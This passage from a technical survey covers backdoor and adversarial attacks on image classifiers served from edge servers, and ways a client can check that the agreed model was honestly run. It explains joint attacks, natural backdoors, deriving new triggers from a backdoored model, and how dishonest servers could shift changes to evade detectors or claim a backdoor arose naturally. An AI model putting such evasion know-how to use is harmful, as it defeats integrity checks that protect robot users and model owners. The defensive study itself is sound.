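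They measured both losses relative to the single attacks. A fidelity loss of 1 is the change to the picture that an adversarial attack needs when it leaves the model alone. A specificity loss of 1 is the damage to other answers when the attacker changes only the model. On German traffic signs, with the model at least 90% confident in the wrong class, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 lowered the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, a specificity loss of 0.1 reduced the other loss by 0.37. (The printed sentence has "specificity" in both places, evidently by mistake.)

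One test on photographs of skin lesions limited each loss to 0.2. Changing only the picture gave the wrong class an average probability of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave it about 0.4. Changing both gave it more than 0.8, which is higher than the sum of the two.

They explain this geometrically. To make a model misclassify an unmodified picture, the attacker has to push out the boundary between two classes until the bulge contains that picture, and other pictures inside the bulge change class too. If the picture moves slightly towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in many dimensions its volume shrinks very fast as its height falls. In 50 dimensions, the volume of a shallow bulge is roughly proportional to its height to the power 25.5, so reducing the height by 5% removes about 73% of the volume.

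The joint attack's advantage in accuracy can still be small in absolute terms. On traffic signs, the attack that changed only the model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.27 percentage points, and the joint attack reduced that loss by about 0.13 points, a difference few owners would notice. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the model-only attack lowered accuracy by 3.83 points, so reducing the loss matters more there.

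An attacker who can alter both the input and the model, and who knows which of the two a service checks, can also lower the chance of detection by shifting more of the change to the other. On the ImageNet subset, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.35 increased the share of attacks caught by a detector of altered inputs from 17% to 53%, and reduced the share caught by a detector of altered models from 63% to 44%.

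Adversarial training gave limited protection. After Pang and colleagues used it to retrain the skin-lesion models, ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a maximum change to the picture a thirtieth as large. The joint attack requires tampering with the model and later altering the query, so the result applies better to an edge operator, who can do both, than to a vandal.

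### Patterns that fool a clean model

The comparison so far assumes that a pattern that works on every picture must come from a tampered model, but some patterns work on clean models too. A universal perturbation is a single change v that an attacker adds to any picture. The attacker leaves θ alone and minimises the loss over many pictures at once:

min over v of Σ L(θ, x + v, t)

An adversarial patch works the same way but replaces a small area of the picture, so an attacker can print it and stick it on a sign. Both count as adversarial examples because the model is unmodified, although the attacker uses them like triggers. The attacker also does the computation only once, so a backdoor no longer has the advantage of needing less computation per query.

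Gao and colleagues call such a pattern a "ghost" backdoor and name two differences from a real one. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the model determines which universal patterns work. Backdoor triggers also usually succeed more often than universal patterns, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a patch attack is easier because it only requires observing the model, while a backdoor attack requires modifying it. However, they note that a backdoor's trigger can be as small as one pixel and that a backdoor can switch the model to a different task. They cite an adversarial example that also switches a model's task, but its changes cover almost 90% of the picture.

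In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for patterns like those of 20 published backdoor attacks. They found 315 such "natural backdoors", at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to be assigned to a single wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed 90% of the verdicts from positive to negative.

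The patch is presumably one of Tao and colleagues' most striking cases, but its success rate is in the same range as that of the stop-sign triggers in *BadNets*, and it is about a fifth of the size of the planted trigger shown beside it. Neither a higher success rate nor a small trigger can therefore reliably separate planted backdoors from natural ones. Neural Cleanse uses a small trigger as the sign of a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it searches for the smallest adversarial patch and relies on the assumption that patches for clean models are larger.

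This assumption can fail. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of the TrojAI contest had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The two kinds differ in how the pattern came to work, and the finished model may contain no trace of that. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and report that further training removed those they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. An owner can use this remedy without first determining whether someone planted the backdoor.

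### Adversarial attacks on a backdoored model

A backdoor planted by one person can also affect the adversarial examples that someone else later computes for the same model. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On a clean model, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly, with about 11% in each of the nine wrong classes. On a backdoored model, more than 40% of the altered pictures got the backdoor's target label. This happened with every target label and with several kinds of trigger.

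They attribute this to some neurons in a backdoored model that respond strongly to the trigger and favour its label. Activating those neurons is often the easiest way to raise the loss, so gradient descent often leads to them. Consistent with this, the altered pictures produce activations similar to those of triggered ones.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a theorem about linear classifiers, which gives a lower bound on the share of the adversarial change that points in the trigger's direction. The bound rises with the number of poisoned examples and the size of the trigger, but it never exceeds 0.38. At that maximum, it guarantees only that the two directions are within about 67.5 degrees of each other. Random directions in a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the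 overlap is real, but the theorem does not establish the paper's claim that the change is "very similar" to the trigger.

Niu and colleagues use the drift to repair models. They compute adversarial examples for the suspect model and train it to label them correctly, which has much the same effect as training it on correctly labelled triggered pictures. As the backdoor fades, this becomes ordinary adversarial training, so it addresses both attacks. It may still fail against the joint attack of Pang and colleagues, which survived adversarial training on the skin-lesion pictures.

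Attackers can use the same connection. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) considers an attacker who has a backdoored classifier but knows neither the trigger nor the training data. The attacker computes adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the classifier, then manually selects colours or cuts out pieces from the altered images to use as new triggers. An edge operator could use this method to exploit a backdoor that someone else planted in the agreed model. The method doesn't work on the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which can be triggered only with the secret key.

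New triggers may also work after a model has been repaired. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, computed the average difference between a model's activations on triggered and on clean pictures. They then used projected gradient descent to alter pictures, with an extra reward for shifting the activations in that direction. After defences had cut the original trigger's success to chance level, pictures altered this way still got the target label more than 90% of the time.

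That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method computes a new change for each picture, and targeted attacks of this kind also fool most undefended models that never had a backdoor. Better evidence is that ordinary projected gradient descent can shift the activations in the same direction, even though its objective does not reward this. Still, owners who test a repaired model only with the original trigger may accept the repair too readily.

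### Whether one detector catches both

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also tested four detectors designed for adversarial examples on pictures containing backdoor triggers. They used models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The trigger was a white square for digits and signs. For faces, they tried a square and a watermark, both with more complex patterns. The table gives the range of AUC scores over these four cases. The models themselves took 1.5 to 7.8 milliseconds per picture.

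| Detector | What it checks | Adversarial examples | Triggered pictures | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | Whether the label changes when noise disturbs the weights | 0.85–0.98 | 0.81–0.97 | 230–437 ms |
| Activation space | Whether successive layers point to the same class | 0.85–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 6–51 ms |
| Kernel density | How close the activations are to those of normal pictures with the same label | 0.78–0.85 | 0.71–1.00 | 3–41 ms |
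| Local intrinsic dimensionality | How the distances to the nearest normal pictures are spread | 0.83–0.93 | 0.76–0.99 | 2–206 ms |

Some detectors thus did better on the attack they weren't designed for. With the square triggers, kernel density scored at least 0.99 on all three tasks. A trigger has to work on every picture, so it tends to push the activations further from normal than a change computed to be as small as possible does. But kernel density scored only 0.71 on the watermark, which covers the whole face.

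Model mutation had to be changed to detect both attacks. Adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between classes, so slight noise in the model's weights often changes their labels. Pictures with a backdoor trigger keep their labels even under noise strong enough to change those of most normal pictures. The tester therefore has to run one test with weak noise to find unstable labels and another with strong noise to find unusually stable ones.

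This stability completely defeats some other detection methods. A detector that blurs the picture or reduces its colours, then checks whether the answer changes, catches many adversarial examples but misses triggers, which survive both changes. STRIP should catch triggers but miss adversarial examples, because superimposing another picture would probably destroy a faint adversarial change, and the answers would then vary as they do for a clean frame.

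The scores come from standard attacks that weren't designed to evade these detectors, and Carlini and Wagner's experience suggests that attackers who adapt to the detectors would do much better. All four methods also need the model's parameters or activations, so the robot can't run them. An honest operator could run the activation-space test within a limit of 100 milliseconds per frame, but not model mutation, which runs up to 100 altered copies of the model.

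### Why a server would use either

An operator who controls all the software on the server has little reason to use a backdoor or an adversarial example, because overwriting the answer takes a few lines of code and always works. These attacks matter mainly when something protects the answer, when the attacker controls only one stage of the service, or when the attacker expects an investigation.

If the model runs inside an attested TEE that signs each answer, the operator can't forge the answer but can still choose which picture goes in. To make an adversarial example, the operator needs a copy of the parameters or, if they are secret, a black-box or transfer attack. An operator who knows a trigger for the agreed model can paste it into the picture without seeing any parameters. If the client encrypts the frame so that only the code inside the TEE can read it, the operator can't usefully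 alter it, but a backdoor in the agreed model still works if the trigger is already in the scene.

Many attackers, such as the vandal and the labelling contractor, do not directly control the answer. For them, a backdoor or an adversarial example may be the only way to cause the error they want.

The attacks also differ in how easily the attacker can deny them. Suppose an auditor runs the agreed model on the robot's own copy of the frame. The auditor gets "stop", which contradicts the server, whether the operator overwrote the answer or altered the frame. But an operator that altered the frame can produce a stored frame for which the agreed model does return "speed limit", and can blame the radio link for the change unless the link uses authenticated encryption.

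If the agreed model contains a backdoor and the scene contains its trigger, the auditor also gets "speed limit", and the server has done nothing wrong. Even if somebody finds the pattern, whoever planted it can say that it arose naturally, and the figures from *EX-RAY* and Tao and colleagues make that claim hard to dismiss without the training data. An operator who plants a backdoor in the server's own copy can't rely on this defence, because comparing that copy with the owner's original file shows that the model changed after delivery.

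## Checking that the agreed model was run on the query

The simplest check on an edge server is to send it queries whose answers the client already knows. Before delivery, the model owner runs the agreed model on a few hundred pictures and gives the client, a robot, the pictures and the resulting posterior vectors. The robot mixes these pictures in with its own frames and compares the server's replies with the stored answers. The stored answers must be the model's outputs, not the true labels, because the model makes mistakes and an honest server will repeat them.

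If the server falsifies a share p of its answers at random, the probability that n hidden checks catch at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the server fails to run the agreed model on 1% of queries (p = 0.01), 300 checks will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a lazy operator skips the model for one query in ten, 29 checks give the same probability. A robot that sends ten frames a second sends 864,000 a day, so 300 extra pictures add only about 0.03% to that number.

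The formula assumes that the server chooses at random which answers to falsify. An attacker who wants the robot to miss one particular stop sign will falsify only the frames that show it. If none of the pictures the client checks shows that sign, it has no chance of detecting the attack, whether it checks 300 pictures or 30,000. If the server does choose at random but falsifies only one answer in a million, the client needs about three million checks for a 95% chance of detection.

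### Pictures that react to a changed model

Ordinary pictures also rarely reveal a changed model, because a backdoored or quantized copy gives nearly all of them the same labels as the original. In VerIDeep, He and colleagues instead compute pictures, called sensitive samples, for which the model's answer is especially likely to change when its weights do.

A weight multiplies a number from the previous layer, so the effect of changing the weight depends on that number. Suppose somebody raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.32. If the neuron that feeds it outputs 0 for a picture, the score stays the same, but if the neuron outputs 5, the score rises by 0.1. The owner doesn't know which weights an attacker will change, so the method looks for a picture x that maximises

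S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

The owner tries to maximize the sum of the squares of the rates at which each output f changes with each weight in W. To do this, the owner starts with a natural picture and adjusts its pixels by gradient ascent, stopping before the change becomes obvious. An attacker computes adversarial examples in much the same way but aims for a wrong answer, while the owner wants an answer that depends as strongly as possible on the exact weights.

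A single picture leaves many neurons inactive, so it can't reveal changes to the weights applied to those neurons' outputs. He et al. therefore generate 100 candidate pictures and repeatedly pick the one that activates the most neurons not activated by earlier picks. In a face-recognition network, ten pictures activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons considered.

Even when the service returned only a label, two sensitive samples detected a backdoored version of that network 99.8% of the time. Two sensitive samples also nearly always detected a traffic-sign network that an attacker had retrained to misread stop signs, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary pictures. Quantization to 8 bits was harder to detect, with one sample succeeding about half the time and ten succeeding 99.96% of the time.

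He and colleagues computed the sensitive samples from the last layer's weights because every attack they knew of changed those weights. TrojanNet, published two years later, leaves all the original weights unchanged and gives the original labels to pictures without its trigger. A client who sees only labels would get the expected answer to every sensitive sample, although the full posterior vectors would differ from the expected ones. Sensitive samples also can't detect a server that runs the right model but sometimes overwrites its answer, and He and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences.

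They claim that the method never raises a false alarm, because inference is deterministic. That holds for one machine with fixed software, but different processors round numbers differently. A picture chosen because tiny changes in the weights alter the model's answer may well be sensitive to rounding too, so the owner should first test the pictures on several kinds of honest server.

### Tests that look like ordinary queries

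A server that recognises a test can pass it by running the agreed model only on that query. In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed tests for use against a dishonest provider that has the model's parameters and a collection of earlier tests.

PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. PublicCheck gradually changes the code of a real picture until the agreed model gives the rebuilt picture a different label, then generates many pictures with codes close to that point. These pictures lie near the boundary between two classes, so if retraining or compressing the model shifts the boundary even slightly, some of their labels are likely to change. Changing the code alters a picture's texture or colour coherently instead of scattering noise over its pixels, and a filter discards any result that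 looks too different from real pictures of its class.

In their experiments, five such pictures were enough to detect every backdoored or compressed model, while randomly chosen ordinary pictures detected the backdoored ones only 10% to 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested how easily a provider could recognise the test pictures. One detector reconstructed each incoming picture with an autoencoder and flagged those it reconstructed poorly. It flagged over 91.2% of test pictures with altered pixels but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. To catch 90% of PublicCheck's pictures, the provider would also have had to flag about half of all ordinary pictures.

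A provider can also train a cheating model to pass tests it has already seen. After training on 1,000 leaked tests per class, a compressed model passed more than 80% of new sensitive samples but under 2% of PublicCheck's new pictures. Wang and colleagues devised these attacks themselves, and the history of adversarial-example detectors suggests that outsiders might find better ones.

The robot's frames also form a continuous stream, so a test picture of another street stands out among nearly identical frames of one crossing, however natural it looks. To go unnoticed, a test would have to show the current scene, and somebody would have to run the agreed model on it to get the right answer. In PublicCheck, a trusted third party produces the tests and issues each one for a single use. PublicCheck's test pictures also lie close to class boundaries, where rounding differences on an honest server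 are most likely to change a label.

### Hiding the tests with cryptography

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) hides the tests by hiding every query. The client and the server run the model together using secure two-party computation, a kind of cryptography in which two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The server can't see the pictures or the answers.

The client has R queries. It makes B copies of each, adds T public pictures with known labels, and shuffles everything. It accepts the results only if the model is accurate enough on the public pictures and all the copies of each query get the same answer. A server that wants to falsify i queries without being able to see them has to hit every copy of those queries and nothing else. The probability of doing so is

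C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the client has four queries, makes two copies of each and adds two public pictures. The server faces ten pictures, which form 45 pairs, and only four of those pairs are two copies of the same query. A server that falsifies two answers therefore succeeds 4 times in 45, or about 9% of the time.

With eight queries, eight copies of each and 100 public pictures, the chance falls to about one in 1.4 trillion, but the server must run the model 164 times, or 20.5 times per useful answer. Larger batches need fewer runs per answer. With 512 queries, five copies of each are enough, which takes about 5.2 runs per answer. Unlike ordinary known-answer checks, this method protects even a single chosen frame, because the attacker can't tell where it is.

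The calculation doesn't cover a server that supplies a backdoored model to the protocol. Every copy of a frame with the trigger gets the same wrong answer, while the public pictures get correct ones, so both checks pass. Fusion requires the server's model to reach a certain accuracy but doesn't require it to be a particular model. Dong and colleagues also build on two-party protocols designed for servers that follow instructions, and assume that these protocols still hide the queries from a server that doesn't.

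The cryptography is very slow. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, each query in a batch of 512 took 8.7 minutes and used 10.1 gibibytes of communication over a simulated long-distance link. This might be fast enough for a hospital that sends off scans overnight, but it is too slow for the robot at a crossing.

### Checks built into the output

CheckNet checks every answer with very little extra computation, but it gives much weaker assurance. One part, CrossCheck, makes the output hard to edit without detection. The model owner replaces the last layer of a ten-class model with one that has, say, 100 outputs, secretly chooses 30 sets of ten outputs, and trains the layer so that each set classifies the picture by itself. The server sees the 100 numbers but doesn't know what they stand for. The client takes a majority vote among the sets and rejects the answer if too few agree. If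 the server has swapped a couple of numbers, the client is likely to reject the answer.

The other part, HashCheck, compares the answer with the query. A fixed random calculation turns the output into a string of bits (for example, 64), and a small network on the client learns to predict those bits from the picture alone. The client rejects the answer if too many bits differ from the prediction. For AlexNet, this check took about 1% as much computation as inference. If the client tolerates up to 16 wrong bits out of 64, a made-up answer whose bits match no better than coin flips would pass about once in 26,000 attempts.

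Comiter and colleagues found replays the hardest to detect. CrossCheck misses them even if the operator doesn't know the secret sets, so HashCheck has to catch them using only a small network's rough estimate of what the large model should have answered.

### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying matrices accounts for most of the computation in a neural network, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard test in the 1970s. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the client picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr.

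Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the client detects the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the client misses the error because the zero removes the second column, which contains it. When each entry of r is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million. If the client draws the entries from a large range of numbers instead, a single test is enough.

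For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary multiplication takes a billion multiplications and the test takes three million. For a single query, if a layer should compute y = xW, the owner can calculate s = Wr once in advance. The checker then compares x · s with y · r, which takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The vector r must stay secret, because a server that knows it can add an error e to y for which e · r is zero, and the check will still pass. Exact comparison requires whole numbers, so the owner has to quantize the model first.

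Freivalds' test covers only the matrix products, so the checker has to do the network's other operations itself, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2018, uses a TEE as the checker. The TEE sends each large product to a fast but untrusted graphics processor in the same machine, checks the result with the test and performs the remaining operations. On standard image classifiers, Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE.

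The robot could in principle replace the TEE, but every layer's output would then have to cross the radio link. The first layer of VGG-16 produces about 3.2 million numbers from a photograph that contains only 150,528. Slalom is practical because its checker, the TEE, sits next to the graphics processor, so Slalom's checks are only as trustworthy as the TEE.

### Proving the whole computation

In a proof system, the server sends a proof along with its answer, so the client doesn't need the intermediate numbers. A server that ran a different computation has practically no chance of producing a valid proof. SafetyNets, published in 2017 by Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg, was an early proof system for neural networks. The client starts with the claimed output and asks the server questions at randomly chosen points. The server's replies turn a claim about one layer into a claim about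 the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains, which the client can check itself. If the server lies at one step, the next random choice almost certainly forces it to lie again, and the client catches the last lie when it checks the claim about the input.

SafetyNets handled only additions and multiplications, so its networks had to square numbers where an ordinary network would replace negative ones with zero. Its experiments used three- and four-layer networks for handwritten digits and speech sounds. By 2021, a system called zkCNN could prove that a 15-million-parameter version of VGG-16 had been run on a CIFAR-10 picture. The proof took 88 seconds to produce and about 59 milliseconds to check. Proof systems multiply the computation needed for inference by 1,000 to 10,000, according to Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection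 in Hosted LLMs*. For a classifier that takes 10 milliseconds, that means 10 to 100 seconds per frame.

Recent work has concentrated on language models. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) compares a new system with ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT on models about the size of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size |
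|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 32-thread processor | 67 minutes | 7.8 KB |
| zkLLM (2024) | One data-centre graphics processor | 15.8 seconds | 126 KB |
| zkGPT (2025) | 32-thread processor | 21.8 seconds | 101 KB |
| NanoZK (2026) | 12 graphics processors | About 2 minutes (projected) | About 83 KB |

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang gives zkLLM's time as 15 minutes. The original zkLLM paper reports just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, so the two figures probably refer to models of different sizes.

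NanoZK proves each layer's computation separately. The server first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. Each proof shows that a layer turned its committed input into its committed output using the committed weights. The client checks the proofs and confirms that each layer's output is the next one's input. NanoZK replaces operations that are hard to express as additions and multiplications with lookups in a table of 65,536 precomputed values. This had no measurable effect on the quality of the model's predictions.

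Wang's proving times for full-size models are projections. Wang measured complete blocks (a transformer's repeating unit) up to a width of 128, where a proof took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. The test machine ran out of memory on a complete block of width 256, and GPT-2's smallest version has twelve blocks of width 768. Wang's estimate for GPT-2 is 68 seconds per block on a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes if the blocks are proved one after another, though separate proofs can run in parallel.

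Verification is slow too. Checking twelve layers at widths up to 256 took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds with 12 threads. Wang projects that checking a model of GPT-2's size would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads. An ordinary computer can run GPT-2 on a short text faster than that, so a client who has the weights would do better to run the model directly. The proof is more useful to an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights. Wang intends it for medical or legal decisions that can wait a few minutes, and rules out live conversation.

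An auditor can save time by checking only some of the layers. If the auditor checks a random half, each audit has at least a 50% chance of catching a server that tampers with one layer, and the chance that ten audits all miss it is about one in a thousand. The auditor must choose the layers after the server has made its commitments, because a server that knows the choice in advance can tamper with the layers that won't be checked.

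### Running the whole model in a TEE

When the whole model runs in a TEE, the robot first checks that the attestation lists the agreed software and the hash of the agreed model. It then encrypts each frame so that only the code in the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE decrypts the frame, runs the model and signs the answer. If the hardware works as intended, the operator can delay or refuse a query but can't change the frame, the model or the answer. This method is fast enough to use on every frame.

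A 2024 benchmark study of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor with a confidential-computing mode, found that turning the mode on slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models by close to zero. A 2025 study measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on the same chip and under 10% on ordinary processors with TEEs. Much of the slowdown on a graphics processor comes from encrypting data on the way in and out, so a small image classifier, which does little computation per picture, may slow down more than a language model.

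Small edge machines rarely have such chips. Their TEEs often cover only the main processor, which leaves the graphics processor unprotected. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by putting only a small verification model in the TEE.

The larger difficulty, raised earlier, is that the edge operator may own the machine and attack its hardware. Besides TEE.fail and Battering RAM, researchers published a third attack of this kind, WireTap, in autumn 2025. The equipment costs about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for TEE.fail, according to the researchers who developed them. The TEE.fail team also showed that an attacker with a stolen processor key can undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors, so adding such a graphics processor doesn't solve the problem.

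Intel and AMD say that their TEEs aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but not for a machine in the operator's own home. An operator who extracts the attestation key can keep signing false statements until the manufacturer revokes it, which will happen only if somebody discovers the theft.

Attacks through software also continue. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a machine's administrator interfere with a program in a protected virtual machine. AMD has issued updates, but the operator has to install them, so a client should refuse attestations that show a version from before the updates.

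### Running the model again

An auditor with a copy of the agreed model can also rerun some of the robot's queries and compare the answers. The robot keeps its frames and the server's signed replies, and the auditor picks from them later. The server can't treat the test queries differently, because it answers them before anybody chooses them. They don't need to be disguised, because they are the robot's own frames.

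If the auditor repeats a random 1% of queries, it has about a 95% chance of catching a server that falsifies 300 answers, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsifies a single answer. The auditor can improve the odds by concentrating on frames where a mistake would be dangerous, such as those from crossings. The result still arrives after the robot has acted, so repeating queries can't stop the robot from driving past the sign, though it does deter a server that has something to lose.

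Honest servers don't always produce identical numbers, because computers round after each operation, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and a second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many queries they process together.

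Honest servers running the same model can produce noticeably different numbers. Liu measured an internal representation of a language model while varying the number format and the software routines, as different honest servers might. The median change was 2.1%, and one change in twenty exceeded 6.5%. An auditor who demanded identical numbers would therefore accuse honest operators.

For a classifier, the auditor can compare the two posterior vectors and accept a small distance. Language models are harder to compare because they usually pick words partly at random, and one different word can change everything after it. TOPLOC, published in 2025, has the server save a fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer as it writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the finished text through the agreed model, which is faster than generating it again,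 and checks whether the same values appear within a tolerance. In the developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm.

DiFR, also from 2025, offers two alternatives. In the first, the server and the auditor sample with the same random seed, so an honest server's tokens should almost always match the auditor's. This method detected compression of the weights to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The second method uses compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needed only two tokens to detect the same change.

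The server has to commit to its fingerprint before it knows whether anybody will check it. Otherwise, it can serve customers from a model that needs less compute and run the agreed one only when an auditor asks. Liu has the server publish a hash that fixes the fingerprint of the whole reply, and the auditor then asks to see randomly chosen parts. This exposed all 17 dishonest servers in Liu's tests. It added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it processed one at a time.

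A server can still run both the agreed model and the cheap one, return the cheap one's answer, and commit to the agreed model's fingerprint. On Liu's system, this took about as long as honest service, so it wouldn't save the operator money. But an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer isn't trying to save money. To catch that attacker, the auditor has to check the fingerprint and also confirm that the agreed model gives the answer the client received.

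A tolerance also lets the server alter its results slightly without being caught. A very small change can switch the label, as in the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.48. Research due for publication in November 2026 reports that deviations within such a tolerance can still do harm. Auditors can narrow the tolerance by agreeing on the hardware, software and batch size in advance, but this is difficult in a pool of edge servers with many owners.

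### Valid proofs of wrong answers

A proof shows that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input. If the agreed model has a backdoor, a server can give a valid proof that the model classified a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", and a TEE will sign the same answer. Wang says that NanoZK doesn't address adversarial examples or data poisoning.

A server can also alter the robot's frame and produce a valid proof for the altered version. To prevent this, the robot must check that the proof refers to its own frame. NanoZK lets the input be either public or hidden behind a commitment, and an auditor who sees only the commitment can't tell which frame it represents. The server must also prove that it did any resizing or decompression correctly, or it can alter the frame during that step.

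Sensitive samples have the same limitation, because the owner computes them from the model as delivered. If that model has a backdoor, a server that runs it faithfully will pass the check. He et al. note that their method can't distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate update, so if an honest operator repaired the backdoor, the repair would probably trigger an alarm.

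## Checking the answer against a second, trusted model

The TEE on a small edge server may be too slow or too small for the full service model, but it can often run a smaller model trained for the same task. Fides, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, runs this smaller verification model in the TEE and the service model outside it. The client gets a posterior vector from each model and judges whether the difference between the two vectors looks natural.

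### How Fides works

The model owner first trains the service model, then makes the verification model by distillation. The verification model starts as a small public model already trained on general pictures. The owner trains only its last layer, to match a mixture of the service model's posterior vectors and the true labels. The vectors count for more at first, and the true labels gain weight later so that the small model can improve on pictures that the large one gets wrong.

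If the small model's accuracy is still below a chosen fraction λ of the service model's, the owner frees one more layer and trains again. With λ at 0.95 and a service model that classifies 80% of pictures correctly, training stops when the small model reaches 76%. Finally, the owner quantizes it to 8 bits. (The printed algorithm swaps the two accuracies in its stopping rule, so it would normally continue until every layer was free. The text has the rule the right way round.)

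The owner sends the verification model to the edge server in encrypted form and releases the key only after remote attestation shows that the right software is running in the TEE. The robot runs its own attestation check, then sends its frame over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Software in the TEE decrypts the frame, passes a copy to the service model outside the TEE, and runs the verification model on the original. Both posterior vectors then go back to the robot.

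The frame has to reach the TEE first. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could alter it before either model ran, and both models would give the same answer for the altered frame. In Fides, the operator can alter only the service model's copy, so the verification model still receives the original frame with the stop sign.

A small neural network on the robot, called the detector, decides whether to accept the answer. Its input is either the two full vectors or a single number that measures how far apart they are.

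### Measuring the difference

One such measure is the Jeffreys divergence. For posterior vectors P and Q, with natural logarithms, it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The measure is zero when the two vectors are identical, and swapping them doesn't change its value. Some authors leave out the halves, which doubles every value. The measure has no upper limit, although Kumar and colleagues call it bounded, because it keeps growing as one model's probability for a class approaches zero and the other's doesn't.

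Suppose the service model gives the robot's frame 0.62 for "stop", 0.30 for "speed limit" and 0.08 for everything else, as in the earlier example, and the verification model gives 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09. The three classes contribute 0.0027, 0.0029 and 0.0012, and half their sum is about 0.003. The middle column of the table compares this value with those for the two ways of switching the prediction. The last column shows the results if the verification model misclassifies the sign and gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10.

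| Answer from the server | Verification model favours "stop" | Verification model favours "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.003 | 0.222 |
| Advanced switch | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| Naive switch | 0.184 | 0.003 |

Falsifying the answer moves it away from the verification model's answer when the two models naturally agree. But if they naturally disagree, the honest answer is already far from the verification model's, and a forgery that favours the runner-up may be closer. In this example, the naive switch looks exactly like honest agreement. A client who rejected every answer whose divergence exceeded some threshold would reject honest answers on difficult pictures and accept some forgeries.

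Kumar and colleagues measured the same reversal on real models. The table gives the average divergences for a pair of ResNet image classifiers before and after prediction switching.

| Pictures | Agree, honest | Agree, switched | Disagree, honest | Disagree, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 13.09 | 4.76 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 9.53 | 4.77 | 3.67 |
| ImageNet | 0.035 | 3.96 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

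The values are much larger than in the worked example because trained classifiers are often extremely confident. If both models give the true class a probability of 0.999998 and the runner-up 0.000002, swapping the two numbers in one model's output produces a divergence of about 13.

On CIFAR-10, a detector could do fairly well by accepting values near 0 and near 5 and flagging those near 2 and near 13. On ImageNet, this would fail when the models disagree, because the honest and switched averages are then only 0.23 apart and each group has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6.

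### The detection game and the detector's training

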